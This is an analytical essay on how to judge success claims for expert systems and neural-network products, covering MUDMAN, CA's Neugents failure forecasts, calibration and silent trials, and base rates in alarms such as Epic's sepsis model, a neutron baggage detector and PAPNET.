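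Sviokla chose Baroid from more than 30 possible sites, partly because it already used its system, MUDMAN, routinely. But everyone who was going to use MUDMAN had already started, so he had to use documents and people's memories to reconstruct how they had worked before. He acknowledged that such self-reports are often suspect, and checked them against the records.

A before-and-after comparison of costs would have been misleading here. Baroid's revenue fell from $710 million in 1981 to $383 million in 1985 as the oil market collapsed, and the company lost about half its employees. The comparison would have shown large savings on staff, almost all of them due to the price of oil. Sviokla recorded how many people and data sources each piece of work drew on, how many versions of the service Baroid could offer, and how well managers thought the work was done. A slump affects these measures less,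 but none of them measures savings in dollars.

MUDMAN's price shows why that amount would have been hard to establish. Baroid charged $350 a day for the program, the same as for a human mud engineer, and advertised the program as working alongside the engineer. A customer who took both therefore paid twice as much for advice and could gain only if the drilling went better. An idle rig could cost $500,000 a day, so preventing one lost day would pay for nearly four years of MUDMAN. Whether the program had prevented one is a matter of opinion, because nobody can drill the same well again without it.

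A smaller claim can be much easier to check. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, quotes a paper from the drug company Eli Lilly about a program that monitored its fermentation tanks. An employee called Phil had previously done this by studying the data himself. Within a few weeks he was satisfied that the program reached the same conclusions he would have, and it took over that part of his job, freeing 40 hours of his time a month. His colleagues could have confirmed this from his working day. It was also clear what to compare the program with, at least until 1993, because Phil would otherwise have done the work himself. He took early retirement that year, and the company would then have had to compare the program with training a replacement.

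### What happened to the systems in a 1987 catalogue

Continued use seems a more objective measure than savings, since a system is either running or not. In the main study, *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), Gill started from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications and used a telephone survey to locate an important subset of the systems and gather detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most of them fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

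Gill found that many systems were short-lived because users did not accept them or the company could not keep the people who had developed them. In other cases, the handover from development to maintenance went badly or the organisation's priorities changed. These systems were not abandoned for failing to meet their technical or economic objectives.

The claim that a system worked can be true even if the system was later abandoned. Suppose a bank's program agrees with its best loan officer on 95 percent of applications. The only employee who understands the rules leaves, nobody updates them after a change in the tax law, and two years later the bank switches the program off. The claim about agreement was true when the bank made it, but the expectation that the bank would keep benefiting was wrong. A buyer needs to examine that expectation separately, by asking who will maintain the program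 and whether the staff want it.

Managerial and technical causes are not always easy to separate, however. Users may reject a program because nobody consulted them, or because it is slow and awkward, which is a defect in the program. Mycin's half-hour consultations would have put doctors off no matter how well the hospital had introduced it. People asked years later why a project ended may also prefer to blame a reorganisation rather than their own rules. Gill's result is good evidence against assuming that the abandoned systems gave bad answers, but weaker evidence that they were good products.

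The one-third figure also doesn't show whether companies abandoned expert systems unusually quickly. Companies replace ordinary software too, so a comparison would require knowing how much of the business software of 1987 was still thriving in 1992. One third is probably too high for expert-system projects in general, because every system in the study had already been successful enough to be listed in a catalogue.

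### Survivors that had changed

Long survival can also be misleading, because a program may keep its name but lose the part that made it an expert system. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, described the eight most influential and widely used systems that Nokia's research centre built between 1986 and 1990. They had worked on these systems themselves, so they knew them in unusual detail but also had a stake in the outcome.

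| System | Task | Lifetime as they listed it |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | designing industrial plants | 1986 to today, at a separate company |
| RFT | designing radio circuits | 1987 to today, user interface only |
| Nokia Planner | planning projects | 1987 to "today(?)", sold by another company |
| MATIAS | assessing farm loans | 1986 to "today(?)", at a bank |
| DXLib | finding technical documents | 1990 to today |
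| CabCon | configuring cables | 1989 to 1996, in trial use |
| DXCON | configuring telephone exchanges | 1990 to 1997 |
| DMG | diagnosing faults in radio links | 1988 to 1992 |

Three of the eight systems had ended within about seven years. The developers added the question marks themselves, so even they were not sure whether anyone still used Nokia Planner and MATIAS.

RFT is the clearest case of a system that stayed in use without its expert rules. Its developers wanted to collect design rules from experienced engineers and pass them on to beginners. They built a prototype fairly easily, but keeping the rules up to date became a problem, and automatic design was too inflexible for engineers whose goals changed as they worked. The complete system never got far beyond a pilot, but its graphical interface for drawing circuits lasted and was later rewritten for Windows. Nokia Planner similarly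 began as an attempt to automate project planning, but its users mostly moved the tasks around by hand, and the developers turned their attention to the display. A telephone survey that recorded only whether these programs were still running would have counted both as successes for expert systems.

Gill's explanation only partly fits the systems that went out of use. Nokia delivered hundreds of telephone exchanges with configurations from DXCON. Some of the system's operations took half an hour, but Nokia kept using it until the fixed-exchange business declined. CabCon had more serious technical faults. Its rules could not produce a wide enough range of cables, and users found its proposals clumsy to correct because it had no graphical interface.

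Nurminen and colleagues also summarised a 1996 study of 130 expert systems at Du Pont, most of them very small and built by one person. Success was associated with factors including the importance of the problem and the characteristics of the developer. The study found no evidence that it depended on managers' support. This fits poorly with Gill's emphasis on management, although a program that one person writes on a personal computer may need less support than one like XCON.

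### How published successes go uncorrected

Nurminen and colleagues noted that published descriptions of expert systems commonly covered prototypes or programs that had been in use for only a short time. When a program later fell out of use, hardly anyone had a reason to publish the fact. Its developer might have left, and the company gained nothing from advertising the end of a project it had once boasted about. Often there was no single event to report, because people consulted the program less and less until somebody noticed that its rules were out of date. Later writers went on citing the original article.

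Catalogues and casebooks draw on these articles, or on interviews with the people who wrote them. Suppose 200 companies build a prototype, 20 of them put it into daily use, and all 20 publish an account. A catalogue will list 20 successes and no failures. Five years later, at Gill's rate, about seven of the systems will be thriving, but the catalogue will still list 20. A manager who reads it cannot tell that only about one in thirty of the prototypes led to a lasting success.

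The reviewers of *The Rise of the Expert Company* noticed this problem at the time. Feigenbaum had told an interviewer that he and his co-authors wanted to include some negative stories but could find none. The first review in *Book Reviews* attributed this to companies' wish to look good and to the book's reliance on interviews with successful developers and champions. The book presented that reviewer's own employer as a success, but the reviewer knew that not every prototype there had succeeded. Another reviewer was tempted to write that there were 50 demonstrators for every system doing real work, but wrote "many" instead. Five years later, Feigenbaum (1993) still credited these systems with "remarkable cost savings".

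Two British surveys tried to find out how many systems were actually in use. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins (1987), in *Expert systems in UK business*, updated a report they had prepared for the government's Alvey programme in 1984. They approached fifteen organisations they expected to have interesting experience, so their sample should have overstated typical use. Even in this sample, the most experienced teams had only 8 to 12 systems in operation, and apart from suppliers, only giant corporations had such teams. A slightly larger group had between two and five. Some famous names in the field had not yet delivered any system into business use.

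Systems could not be counted nationally because companies kept them secret. The closer a project came to giving a firm an advantage over its competitors, the less the firm would say about it, and people at the firms talked most freely about their simplest programs. The published record may therefore omit some of the most valuable systems as well as failures, so it does not necessarily make results look better than they were.

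Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched the literature for "real" expert systems, as opposed to prototypes and demonstrators, and found few reports of any at work. They added that unreported systems might exist. In the successes they did find, good software practice seemed to matter more than the expert-system technology. By contrast, *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use and called them indispensable tools for effective management. Almost all of its papers dated from 1986 or later, so timing may explain some of the difference. But the survey relied on publications and could show only that someone had once reported each system as operational. If the 440 lasted no better than the systems Gill traced, about 150 would have been thriving five years after they were listed.

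### The $4 billion forecast

Market forecasts were another kind of success claim, made for the whole industry. Gill mentions a predicted $4 billion market that turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller. Gaines reproduces a 1985 projection that sales of AI products would grow from $719 million that year to $4,245 million in 1990, and Gill may well have had this forecast or a similar one in mind.

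Expert systems made up only $810 million, or about a fifth, of the $4 billion forecast for 1990. The forecast also covered vision, speech and language products, and its largest item was $1,570 million for "AI computers". Quoting the $4 billion as a forecast for expert systems alone makes their shortfall look far larger than it was.

Sales still fell far short of the 1985 forecast. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter article from Cutter Information Corp., estimated that American sales of software for building expert systems in 1989 were about $30 million for mid-priced tools and $22 million for mainframe tools. Cheap tools for personal computers added little, since the one that dominated sales cost $249 or less. The 1985 forecast had put expert systems at $570 million for 1989. The gap is about tenfold, though the comparison is loose because the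 forecast may have included consulting and finished systems as well as tools.

The newsletter's own forecasts, made only a year ahead, had also been too high. Its editors had forecast 1989 sales of 7,000 mid-priced tools and 400 mainframe tools, but now estimated that vendors had sold about 4,500 and 237. They called their method "less than scientific". They had asked vendors for sales figures, added what they had heard in conversation and adjusted the result until it looked consistent. When they could check their older figures, they usually found them a little high, as one might expect when vendors supply the numbers. Several vendors who had cooperated in earlier years were reluctant to do so after a bad 1989. The editors still predicted that 1990 would be good and that 1991 and 1992 would be even better.

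Customers may have been satisfied with expert systems despite poor sales, since vendors can miss their targets simply because a technology gets cheaper. Much of the forecast revenue depended on customers buying expensive specialised workstations, but by 1989 they could run expert systems on mainframes and personal computers, some of which they already owned. Cutter Information Corp. reported that the companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident, and estimated that several hundred medium to large systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use.

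Gaines goes further and argues that the technology was absorbed more than it failed. He credits the AI pioneer Donald Michie with observing that people stop calling a method intelligent once they understand how it works. Blaze Software, for instance, adapted tools from an expert-system shell so companies could write "business rules" for their ordinary databases. Gaines concedes that the forecasts did not come true and that most shell vendors on an old list no longer existed, but he regards absorption as a sign of achievement.

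He is probably right about the technique, since companies still write rules of this kind. But absorption is easy to overstate, because almost any abandoned program contained some idea that later software also uses. A company that bought a loan adviser in 1987 and dropped it in 1990 got nothing back when other firms began writing business rules ten years later. To count a particular system as absorbed, someone has to trace what became of it, as the Nokia developers did when they found that only RFT's drawing screen was still in use.

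## Neural networks that promised to predict computer failures

In December 1998 Computer Associates (CA), one of the world's largest software companies, began selling Neugents, short for "neural agents", a product that made forecasts about its customers' own computers. One advertised message gave a 95 percent probability that a server named AB232 would run out of virtual memory in approximately 45 minutes. Customers could not easily test such messages, because acting on a warning may prevent the failure that would have proved it right. A forecast would otherwise seem easier to check than a savings figure, since it names an event and a time. No outside laboratory seems to have published a test of the messages either.

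### From a server's history to a percentage

CA acquired the technology in December 1997 by buying AI Ware, a firm that had worked heavily on industrial process control, according to ESJ's *CA's Neugents Aim to Make IT Infrastructure Smarter*. CA announced Neugents in April 1998 and sold them as an add-on to Unicenter TNG, its software for managing company networks. The launch press release listed a starting price of $2,000 for servers running Windows NT (Computer Associates, 1998).

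Most monitoring software of the time compared each reading with a threshold set by an administrator. Vinberg, Cass and colleagues described the problem with this in their patent on CA's system, *Method and apparatus for system state monitoring using pattern recognition*, first filed in May 1998. A monitor might track a thousand measurements on one computer, they wrote, and limits that suited a database server could be wrong for a web server. Their system worked out what was usual from recorded measurements.

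If a server has only two measurements, memory in use and messages per minute, each pair of readings is a point on a chart. Over a few weeks the points gather in clusters, perhaps one for quiet nights, one for busy mornings and one for the evening backup. The software finds these clusters, which the inventors called common modes, and then raises an alarm when a new pair of readings falls outside all of them. The procedure is the same with hundreds of measurements, except that the chart has hundreds of dimensions.

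To predict a failure, the software also needs a person, or another program that logs breakdowns, to label the bad modes. It then counts how often the server has passed from each mode to each of the others. When the server enters a mode that has usually led to a bad one, the software issues an early warning. In AFCEA's *Data-Sifting Intelligent Agents Nourish Virtual Environments*, Brandon Musler, CA's director of product strategy, explained the percentages in much the same way, as the share of past occasions on which each outcome had followed the same state.

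If so, a figure of 95 percent means that the server entered the warning state at least 20 times during the recordings and ran out of memory after at least 19 of them. Few companies would have kept using a server that failed so often. CA may have pooled records from many servers, or calculated some percentages differently, since it described Neugents as a hybrid of neural networks and other methods. Percentages based on a short history are unreliable. Three failures out of three gives "100 percent", but a state that leads to failure only half the time will produce that record one time in eight.

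The method also can't give a probability for a kind of failure it has never recorded. In the press release, Rob Raeseman of the Jacksonville Electric Authority praised Neugents for noticing trouble that nobody had imagined. That fairly describes the alarm for unusual states, but the probabilities depend on earlier failures. Vinberg and colleagues acknowledged that even the simpler alarm could go wrong if the software had learned from the first month of a quarter and was then used during end-of-quarter accounting.

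### What the first users reported

IT World Canada's *CA, Tivoli tools take aim at downtime* described the closest thing to a published test, a trial of Neugents at Brigham Young University in Utah before their release. The software warned that one section of the network would go down in 20 minutes. Staff reset a router and the warning went away. Sorrel Jakins, the university's director of server systems, noted that this did not prove the warning had been accurate. When the same warning appeared several days later, Jakins did nothing, and the section went down after about 20 minutes.

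Jakins deserves credit for leaving the router alone, because that was the only way to test the forecast. The forecast was right about both the place and the time. Still, it was only one forecast, and the second of a pair that probably had the same cause. Jakins also said that the university "never had a false prediction", but that claim must include warnings like the first one, which staff had acted on and so could not test.

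In a similar story in CA's press release, the computer services firm DAOU Systems said that Neugents gave a server a 100 percent probability of severe slowdown, and that staff watched it slow down. CA chose which users to quote, and none of them reported how many warnings they had received or how many failures had occurred without a warning.

### The doubts and the supporters' case

ESJ's *Predicting Your Network's Future* quoted Jasmine Noel, an analyst at D.H. Brown Associates, around the time of the launch. She thought Neugents a really good idea "if they can make it work". But the first version concentrated on Windows NT machines, and a network has many parts besides servers. Noel also pointed out that every change to a network alters what is normal, so the software might never finish learning if the network changed often enough. She expected it to do well on a stable network where only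 the PCs changed.

Steve Johnson of MIL 3 argued that by the time such software detected a problem, it was generally too late. Ed Gillis of Hewlett-Packard compared Neugents' one hour of notice with the six months a company might want for buying processors, memory and disks. Both men were selling a competing product, which their companies were developing together and which simulated a network under the loads its owner expected in future. Gillis was also comparing two different jobs, since an hour is plenty of time to restart a program that is slowly using up memory but doesn't help a company that has outgrown its server.

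Ray Paquet, an analyst at Gartner, told IT World Canada that this was "frankly unproven technology". He expected it to matter in the long run, but worried that its calculations would slow down the servers it monitored.

The best argument for Neugents was the trouble caused by the thresholds they replaced. Steve Foote of the market-research firm Hurwitz Group pointed to the work of maintaining separate rules for each system, and Musler said that fixed thresholds produced so many false alarms that staff began to ignore them all. IndustryWeek's *Computer Associates International Inc. Islandia, N.Y* (2004), which describes the product before its release despite its date, quotes an enthusiastic report that Foote wrote in April 1998. Neugents went on sale eight months later, so the report could not have drawn on experience with the finished product.

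Patrick Dryden, an analyst at Giga Information Group, told AFCEA about a success at one company. The software detected an employee downloading an extraordinary amount of data on a Saturday, when activity was usually low. The employee was about to leave and was taking proprietary information. The example shows the value of an alarm for unusual states, and it does not depend on any percentage.

Neither side gave the number of right and wrong warnings. Both argued from how the technology worked, which can show where it might fail but not how often it does.

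### Paying for proof

By late 2000 CA was charging separately to show customers that Neugents worked. ESJ's *Neugents May Be Hot, but Sales Are Not*, published that November, described "Express Discovery", in which CA staff spent 30 or 60 days at a customer's site for $75,000 or $100,000. Carl Hartman, a CA vice president, said the staff were there to prove the product worked on the customer's own data and systems, and that they had been very successful.

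Testing on the customer's own systems was sensible, since results from a university's servers would have revealed little about a bank's. But the trial was weakened by who ran it and how long it lasted. Hartman did not say what result would have counted as failure. CA had also told IndustryWeek that the software needed about a month to learn a network's patterns, which would take up the entire 30-day visit unless the customer already had suitable logs. A company whose important servers fail ten times a year in total would see about one failure in that time.

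The product was selling poorly by then. Hartman said that CA was pleased with sales but would love to sell a lot more. Paul Mason, an analyst at IDC, cited "a lack of belief it will do what CA says it will do". He blamed the marketing, and said that the early versions were supposed to work as soon as a customer installed them but did not. Before the launch, CA had said that setup took 20 to 30 minutes. In August 2000, Hartman was promoting a new version called Neugents ii, at $225,000 per server licence. Menke reported in *CA's Neugents will help detect fraud, track trends* that Hartman said neural networks had previously required "math doctorates to get up and running".

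Dryden, by then at another firm, thought managers of computer operations should have "gobbled up" Neugents, and suggested that many didn't trust a machine over a human expert. Hartman found business departments less resistant than IT departments. The IT staff may have feared for their jobs, or they may have doubted the forecasts because they knew how servers fail. Weak sales don't show which explanation was right, and they aren't evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

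CA had meanwhile turned towards predicting customers' behaviour. DQ India's *CA's Big e-Change* reported that a London clothing company used its 1998 data to predict its 10,000 best customers of 1999, and that according to CA the predictions were 55 percent accurate. This is a much better kind of claim than a testimonial, because a fixed number of forecasts can be compared with a year of sales. But the magazine treated the 55 percent as a response rate to advertising, and contrasted it with the 2 percent that the company would normally get by writing to a third of a million people. The two percentages probably measure different things. A 2 percent response from that many people is about 6,700 replies, so if 5,500 of them came from the chosen 10,000, the software had found over four-fifths of the buyers in 3 percent of the mailing list. A fairer comparison would have been with the 10,000 customers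 who spent most in 1998, whom the company could easily have listed without the software.

### What became of Neugents

CA kept extending the technology, and in February 2002 ESJ's *Neugents Come to the Mainframe* (2002) reported a version for IBM mainframes. In February 2014, CA Technologies told customers in *CA NSM End of Life Announcement* (2014) that it would stop supporting NSM, the later name of the Unicenter product. It is unclear when CA stopped selling the original server warnings, and there is no public record of a technical failure that ended them.

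The technology was still in at least one CA product that year. Broadcom's *Functional Description*, a manual page with a 2014 copyright, explains how a mainframe capacity-planning tool used Neugents to forecast workload. Noel had complained in the 1990s that CA didn't want to talk about capacity planning. The tool reported the average gap between its model's values and the actual ones to show how well the model fitted. A close fit to old data doesn't guarantee a good forecast, but an analyst can check the forecast against the next month's workload. The check still works if the analyst buys a bigger processor in response, because the purchase doesn't remove the work.

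### What a test of the warnings would have to count

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that those it rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. A long unbroken run of correct predictions can therefore be a sign of poor calibration. CA's press release gave a sample warning of a 70 percent chance of a slowdown. If 30 such warnings all came true, the software would be understating the risk.

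Checking calibration takes more warnings than one might expect. Suppose a customer collects 20 warnings issued with 95 percent confidence and accepts the product if at least 19 come true. A system that is right only 80 percent of the time gets all 20 right with probability 0.8²⁰, or 1.2 percent, and exactly 19 right with probability 20 × 0.8¹⁹ × 0.2, or 5.8 percent, so it passes about 7 percent of the time. A system that is right 95 percent of the time would fail the same test about one time in four.

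With 100 warnings and a pass mark of 90, the weaker system would pass less than 1 percent of the time and the better one would fail about 1 percent of the time. These calculations assume that the warnings are independent, but twenty warnings about one faulty program on one server are closer to a single piece of evidence.

Calibration is not enough by itself. If one server in a hundred fails on an average day, a program can give every server a 1 percent chance every day and be perfectly calibrated without identifying which servers are most at risk. The customer also has to count missed failures. A monitor can be correct in 19 of its 20 warnings and still miss 81 of 100 failures.

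Lead time, the interval between a warning and the failure, needs a minimum so that someone has time to act, and a maximum so that the failure comes soon enough to count as the one predicted. If a server fails at random about once every ten days, a warning issued at a random moment has a 0.4 percent chance of being followed by a failure within an hour, about 10 percent within a day and about 50 percent within a week. A vendor who can count any failure in the following week will therefore look right about half the time by guessing.

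The last check is whether a simpler method would have done as well. Suppose AB232 has 90 megabytes of memory left and is using up two more every minute. A straight-line forecast shows that it will run out in 45 minutes. CA claimed that Neugents went well beyond such trend analysis, and they may have done so for failures involving many measurements at once. A customer could have tested this by running a straight-line forecast and an ordinary threshold on the same servers and counting the failures that only Neugents caught.

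### When acting on a warning removes the evidence

All these counts require knowing what would have happened if nobody had acted. Staff who respond to every warning and then see no failure can't tell whether they prevented one or responded to a false alarm. Steve Mann, another CA vice president, told IndustryWeek that customers testing Neugents were solving problems without users noticing, but users would also have noticed nothing if every warning had been false.

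The simplest solution is to run the monitor silently, recording its warnings where the staff can't see them, and compare them with the failure log after a few months. The company is no worse off, since it had no such warnings before. A faster version replays old records. The customer gives the vendor the logs from January to June for training, then feeds the software the readings from July onwards while keeping the list of failures to itself. Express Discovery could have worked this way.

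A silent trial tests the forecasts but can't show whether staff could have used them. To test that, the software can show some warnings and hide others at random. The table gives three invented results, each from 200 warnings, half of them hidden.

| Failures after 100 hidden warnings | Failures after 100 shown warnings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | Good forecasts, and staff prevented about 60 failures |
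| 80 | 78 | Good forecasts that staff could do little about |
| 5 | 4 | Nearly all false alarms |

A company that showed every warning would have only the middle column, and would think the third product was the best. The warnings to hide must be picked at random, because staff who choose for themselves will ignore the ones they already doubt. The software must also hide repeats of the same warning, or the staff will see it a few minutes later. Few hospitals would agree to hide warnings about the server that holds patients' records. They could exempt that server, but the result would then apply only to their other machines.

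### How researchers tested neural networks in the 1990s

Academic researchers of the period did not set vendors a demanding example. Prechelt (1996), in *A Quantitative Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms*, examined 190 articles on learning algorithms from four well-known journals. Nearly all of them proposed a new algorithm. He sorted the problems used to test the algorithms by the source of their data. Artificial problems used data from a simple formula, such as a sine wave. Realistic ones used a detailed simulation, for example of a robot's movements, and real ones used measurements from the physical world.

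Twenty-nine percent of the articles included no realistic or real problem, and a third included no comparison with an existing algorithm. None included more than three real problems. Prechelt then set what he called a very modest standard of two realistic or real problems and a comparison with one other algorithm. About 148 articles, or 78 percent, fell short of it.

Prechelt did the counting alone and nobody checked it, but he left out borderline articles and short notes to avoid exaggerating the problem. His method can only identify weak testing, because an article that met the standard might still have used irrelevant problems or measured the wrong thing.

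In 1998, Monica Adya and Fred Collopy reviewed 48 studies of neural networks in business forecasting, published between 1988 and 1994. They checked whether each study had compared its network properly with alternatives and whether the network was well built. Only 11 studies passed both tests. They also gave weight to another 11, which had sound comparisons and favourable results despite flaws in the networks. Of these 22 studies, 18 supported neural networks. That was a reason for optimism about the technique, although half of the 22 were included partly because their results were favourable. The review gave buyers little information about any particular product.

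### A later predictor built on repair records

IBM later tried to predict server trouble over a longer period. *IBM Predictive Analytics Reduces Server Downtime* (Bogojeska, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system called PASIR, which IBM had used in more than 360 customers' computing environments since 2013. Support staff write tickets when something goes wrong. PASIR uses machine learning to pick out the tickets that involve a server outage, then looks for links between the outages and each server's configuration and workload. The same team wrote in ERCIM News that PASIR was meant to help companies decide which equipment to modernise, a choice they often made by simple business rules.

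This answers Gillis's complaint about short notice, because a manager who knows which servers are prone to trouble has time to replace them. The tickets are also a better reference standard than a customer's memory, since staff write them whether or not anyone is testing a forecast. But a program sorts the tickets, so any it misclassifies cause errors in the count of outages. An earlier IBM paper, *On the adoption and impact of predictive analytics for server incident reduction*, reported 130 environments. The growth to 360 shows that IBM's support groups kept using PASIR, but not how accurate it is.

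Replacing the servers with the most outages can appear to work even if the new servers are no better. Imagine 1,000 identical servers that each average one outage a year, at random. About 19 of them will have four or more outages in a given year, averaging 4.2. If the company replaces those 19 with machines that are no better, their outages will fall to about one each the next year, an apparent improvement of more than 75 percent. To separate the effect of replacement from luck, the company could draw lots to decide which half of the flagged servers to replace first, then compare outages in the two halves a year later.

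## Alarm systems in the field: detection rates, false alarms and base rates

Alarm systems for patients or luggage check far more cases than a server monitor does, and most of those cases contain nothing to find. Vendors usually give a detection rate for these products, and sometimes a false-alarm rate. A hospital or airport can't work out from these two rates how often an alarm will be right, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases checked that contain what the system is meant to detect.

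### How the base rate changes an alarm's value

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that set off the alarm. Specificity is the share of other cases that do not set it off. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right. Staff who answer the alarms notice positive predictive value most, but vendors advertise it less than the other two measures.

The sepsis alarm sold by the medical-records company Epic is a good example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the alarm had a sensitivity of 33 percent and a specificity of 83 percent at a hospital system where 7 percent of stays involved sepsis. Out of 1,000 such stays, 70 involve sepsis, and the alarm catches 33 percent of them, or about 23. Of the other 930, it wrongly flags 17 percent,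 or about 158. So 23 of 181 alarms are right:

predictive value = (0.33 × 0.07) / (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.93) = 12.7 percent

The researchers' figure was 12 percent because the base rate was just under 7 percent. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to places with other base rates.

| Base rate | Correct alarms per 1,000 stays | False alarms per 1,000 stays | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
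| 1% | 3 | 168 | 2% |
| 7% | 23 | 158 | 13% |
| 30% | 99 | 119 | 45% |

Two vendors could therefore truthfully advertise identical figures, even if one sold to intensive-care units where many patients are infected and the other to general wards. The first vendor's alarms would be right almost half the time and the second's about one time in fifty. Gunshot and weapons detectors have the same problem, since gunshots and weapons are also rare.

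Most of these products calculate a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms.

### A neutron detector for airline baggage

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) had been building an explosives detector under a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contract since 1985. The detector used a method called thermal neutron analysis.

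In *Technology Against Terrorism* (1991), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) described a neutron-based explosives detector for airline baggage. A conveyor carried each suitcase through a bath of slow neutrons from a radioactive source. Most explosives are dense in nitrogen, whose nuclei absorb some of the neutrons and emit gamma rays of a characteristic energy. Detectors around the bag recorded the rays, and software made a rough map of the nitrogen. A neural network, trained on bags with and without simulated explosives, then decided whether to raise the alarm. In *Detection of explosives in checked airline baggage using an artificial neural system*, Shea and Lin (1989) reported that the network outperformed the standard statistical method over a substantial range on field-test data. This fairly compared two ways of analyzing the same signals, but did not show whether the signals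 were good enough.

SAIC claimed that its thermal neutron activation machine found 95 percent of bombs, with a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent. The figures came from acceptance tests at the San Francisco and Los Angeles airports in 1987 and 1988. In *Thermal Neutron Activation (TNA) Explosive Detection System (EDS)*, a company representative called the first figure an "accuracy rate". That term is misleading because bombs are so rare that a machine that never raised an alarm would be accurate on almost every bag.

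The FAA and SAIC had designed and run the tests together, and the people present knew which bags held the simulated explosives. Blinding matters less for an automatic machine than for a human judge, but testers who know the answers can still skew the results by how they choose and load the bags. More seriously, they attached the simulated explosives to the outside of the luggage, where no terrorist would put a bomb. OTA pointed out that if the network had also learned from unrealistic samples, it might not do as well on bombs packed among clothes.

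The test bombs were also too big. Lee Grodzins, a physicist who advised the FAA, told the Los Angeles Times (*FAA's New Bomb Detector Flawed, Researchers Say*) that the agency had asked for a machine that would find about 2.5 pounds of explosive. Experts in the same article thought the Lockerbie bomb weighed less than one pound, while TIME's *False Alarms or No Alarms?* estimated between one and two pounds. On either estimate, the 95 percent figure could be correct and still not apply to a bomb like the one at Lockerbie, which had created the demand for the machine.

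Congress nevertheless passed a law in June 1989 that gave the FAA sixty days to require detectors at least as good as this one. In its final rule, published that September, the FAA called the technology "the only existing, proven system" and set a goal of 860 machines by 1999, with a smaller programme of 300 as an alternative.

The first machine went into service that month at Kennedy Airport in New York, where it examined about 350 bags a day. Its false-alarm rate was significantly higher than in the acceptance tests. Adding an X-ray scanner lowered the rate, but it was still high enough to clog the airport if every bag had to be screened. Luggage varies with the airport, the flight and the season, and wool, leather and especially plastic ski boots could set off false alarms. SAIC said that running a suspect bag through again cut false alarms to a very few percent, but acknowledged that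 this also reduced detection. If the two runs were independent, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would fall to 0.25 percent and a 95 percent detection rate to about 90 percent. But false alarms would fall by less than that, because a ski boot contains the same amount of nitrogen on both runs.

### Fifty million false alarms

US airlines handled close to a billion bags a year, and OTA knew of six bombs placed in aircraft baggage in 1989. If all six had been among those billion bags, and large enough for the machine to find, the advertised rates would give five or six correct alarms and 50 million false ones. For half its alarms to be right, a detector with the same sensitivity could raise only one false alarm in about 175 million bags. No screening machine could come close to that, so a low predictive value was not in itself a reason to reject this one. The important consideration was the burden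 of clearing false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, staff would have to inspect about 30 bags for a typical jumbo-jet flight, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Tsahi Gozani, who developed the machine at SAIC, argued that an imperfect system was far better than nothing. He said Swiss airports already searched a quarter of bags by hand, and the detector would give them a reason to open particular ones. This argument is strong because staff who open 5 percent of bags at random will find 5 percent of the bombs. If a machine flagged 5 percent of bags and found even half of the small bombs, staff would find ten times as many with the same amount of searching. But Gozani conceded that the false-alarm rate would rise "dramatically" if the machine had to find smaller bombs. OTA described the public data on this trade-off as sparse, so outsiders could not tell how much better the machine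 would be than random searching.

The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990) objected to the planned purchases. According to TIME, it contended that machines set to find a Lockerbie-sized bomb gave too many false alarms. The Office of Technology Assessment, in the summary of its report, called mass purchase "inadvisable" but added that no rival had yet proved better. It also wanted a testing authority independent of the FAA, which had paid for the research and so seemed to have a stake in the result. The FAA had given a competitor's vapour detector a stricter, double-blind test. The detector did poorly, and its maker complained, with some justice, that the neutron machine had faced an easier test.

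OTA recommended combining methods. For example, screeners could select bags by passenger profile, check those with X-rays and a vapour detector, and send only the doubtful ones to a neutron machine. This helps because each stage raises the base rate for the next. If the first stage picked out 2 percent of bags and they included most of the bombs, bombs would be up to fifty times as common among those bags as among all bags.

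The FAA bought six machines for airport trials, at a cost of about $15 million, but the mass purchase did not follow. In 1993 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, wrote that advanced detectors were promising but had not yet been shown to work in an airport. *Aviation Security* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, said the FAA had made little progress in bringing new detectors into everyday use. Testing did improve, and the FAA developed a protocol in consultation with the council that provided for a standard set of bags, a dedicated test site and an analysis of false alarms. The National Academies published the protocol.

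### PAPNET and smears already judged negative

PAPNET, a neural-network system for examining cervical smears, rechecked slides that specialists had already judged negative, so the base rate of abnormal slides was lower than in initial screening. Specialists inspect the cells in a smear under a microscope for signs of cancer or of changes that may lead to it. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*, human screening finds only 50 to 70 percent of high-grade precancerous changes, and different observers reach different results. PAPNET appeared in 1992 as the first commercial automatic screening system, and regulators approved it for rescreening.

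Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 smears, of which 100 come from women with a high-grade lesion. Specialists find 60 of the lesions and wrongly flag 2 percent of the healthy smears. That leaves 9,742 smears judged negative, including 40 with a missed lesion, so the base rate in this group is 0.4 percent, down from 1 percent in the full set. Now suppose a machine flags 80 percent of smears with lesions and 10 percent of healthy ones. If it were used on all 10,000 smears, 7.5 percent of its alarms would be correct. If it were used only on the smears judged negative, it would flag 32 missed lesions and 970 healthy smears, and about 3 percent of its alarms would be correct.

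The second use may still be the better one, because each of the 32 women would otherwise have been falsely reassured. A second specialist who reread all 9,742 slides and found 60 percent of the remaining lesions would find 24, for almost ten times as much work. But the lesions that the first specialist missed are probably harder than average to see, and some slides contain no abnormal cells because the sample missed the lesion. The detection rates of 80 and 60 percent are therefore both likely to be too high for rescreening. A cost study has to compare the machine with a human second reader on slides that a first reader actually passed as negative.

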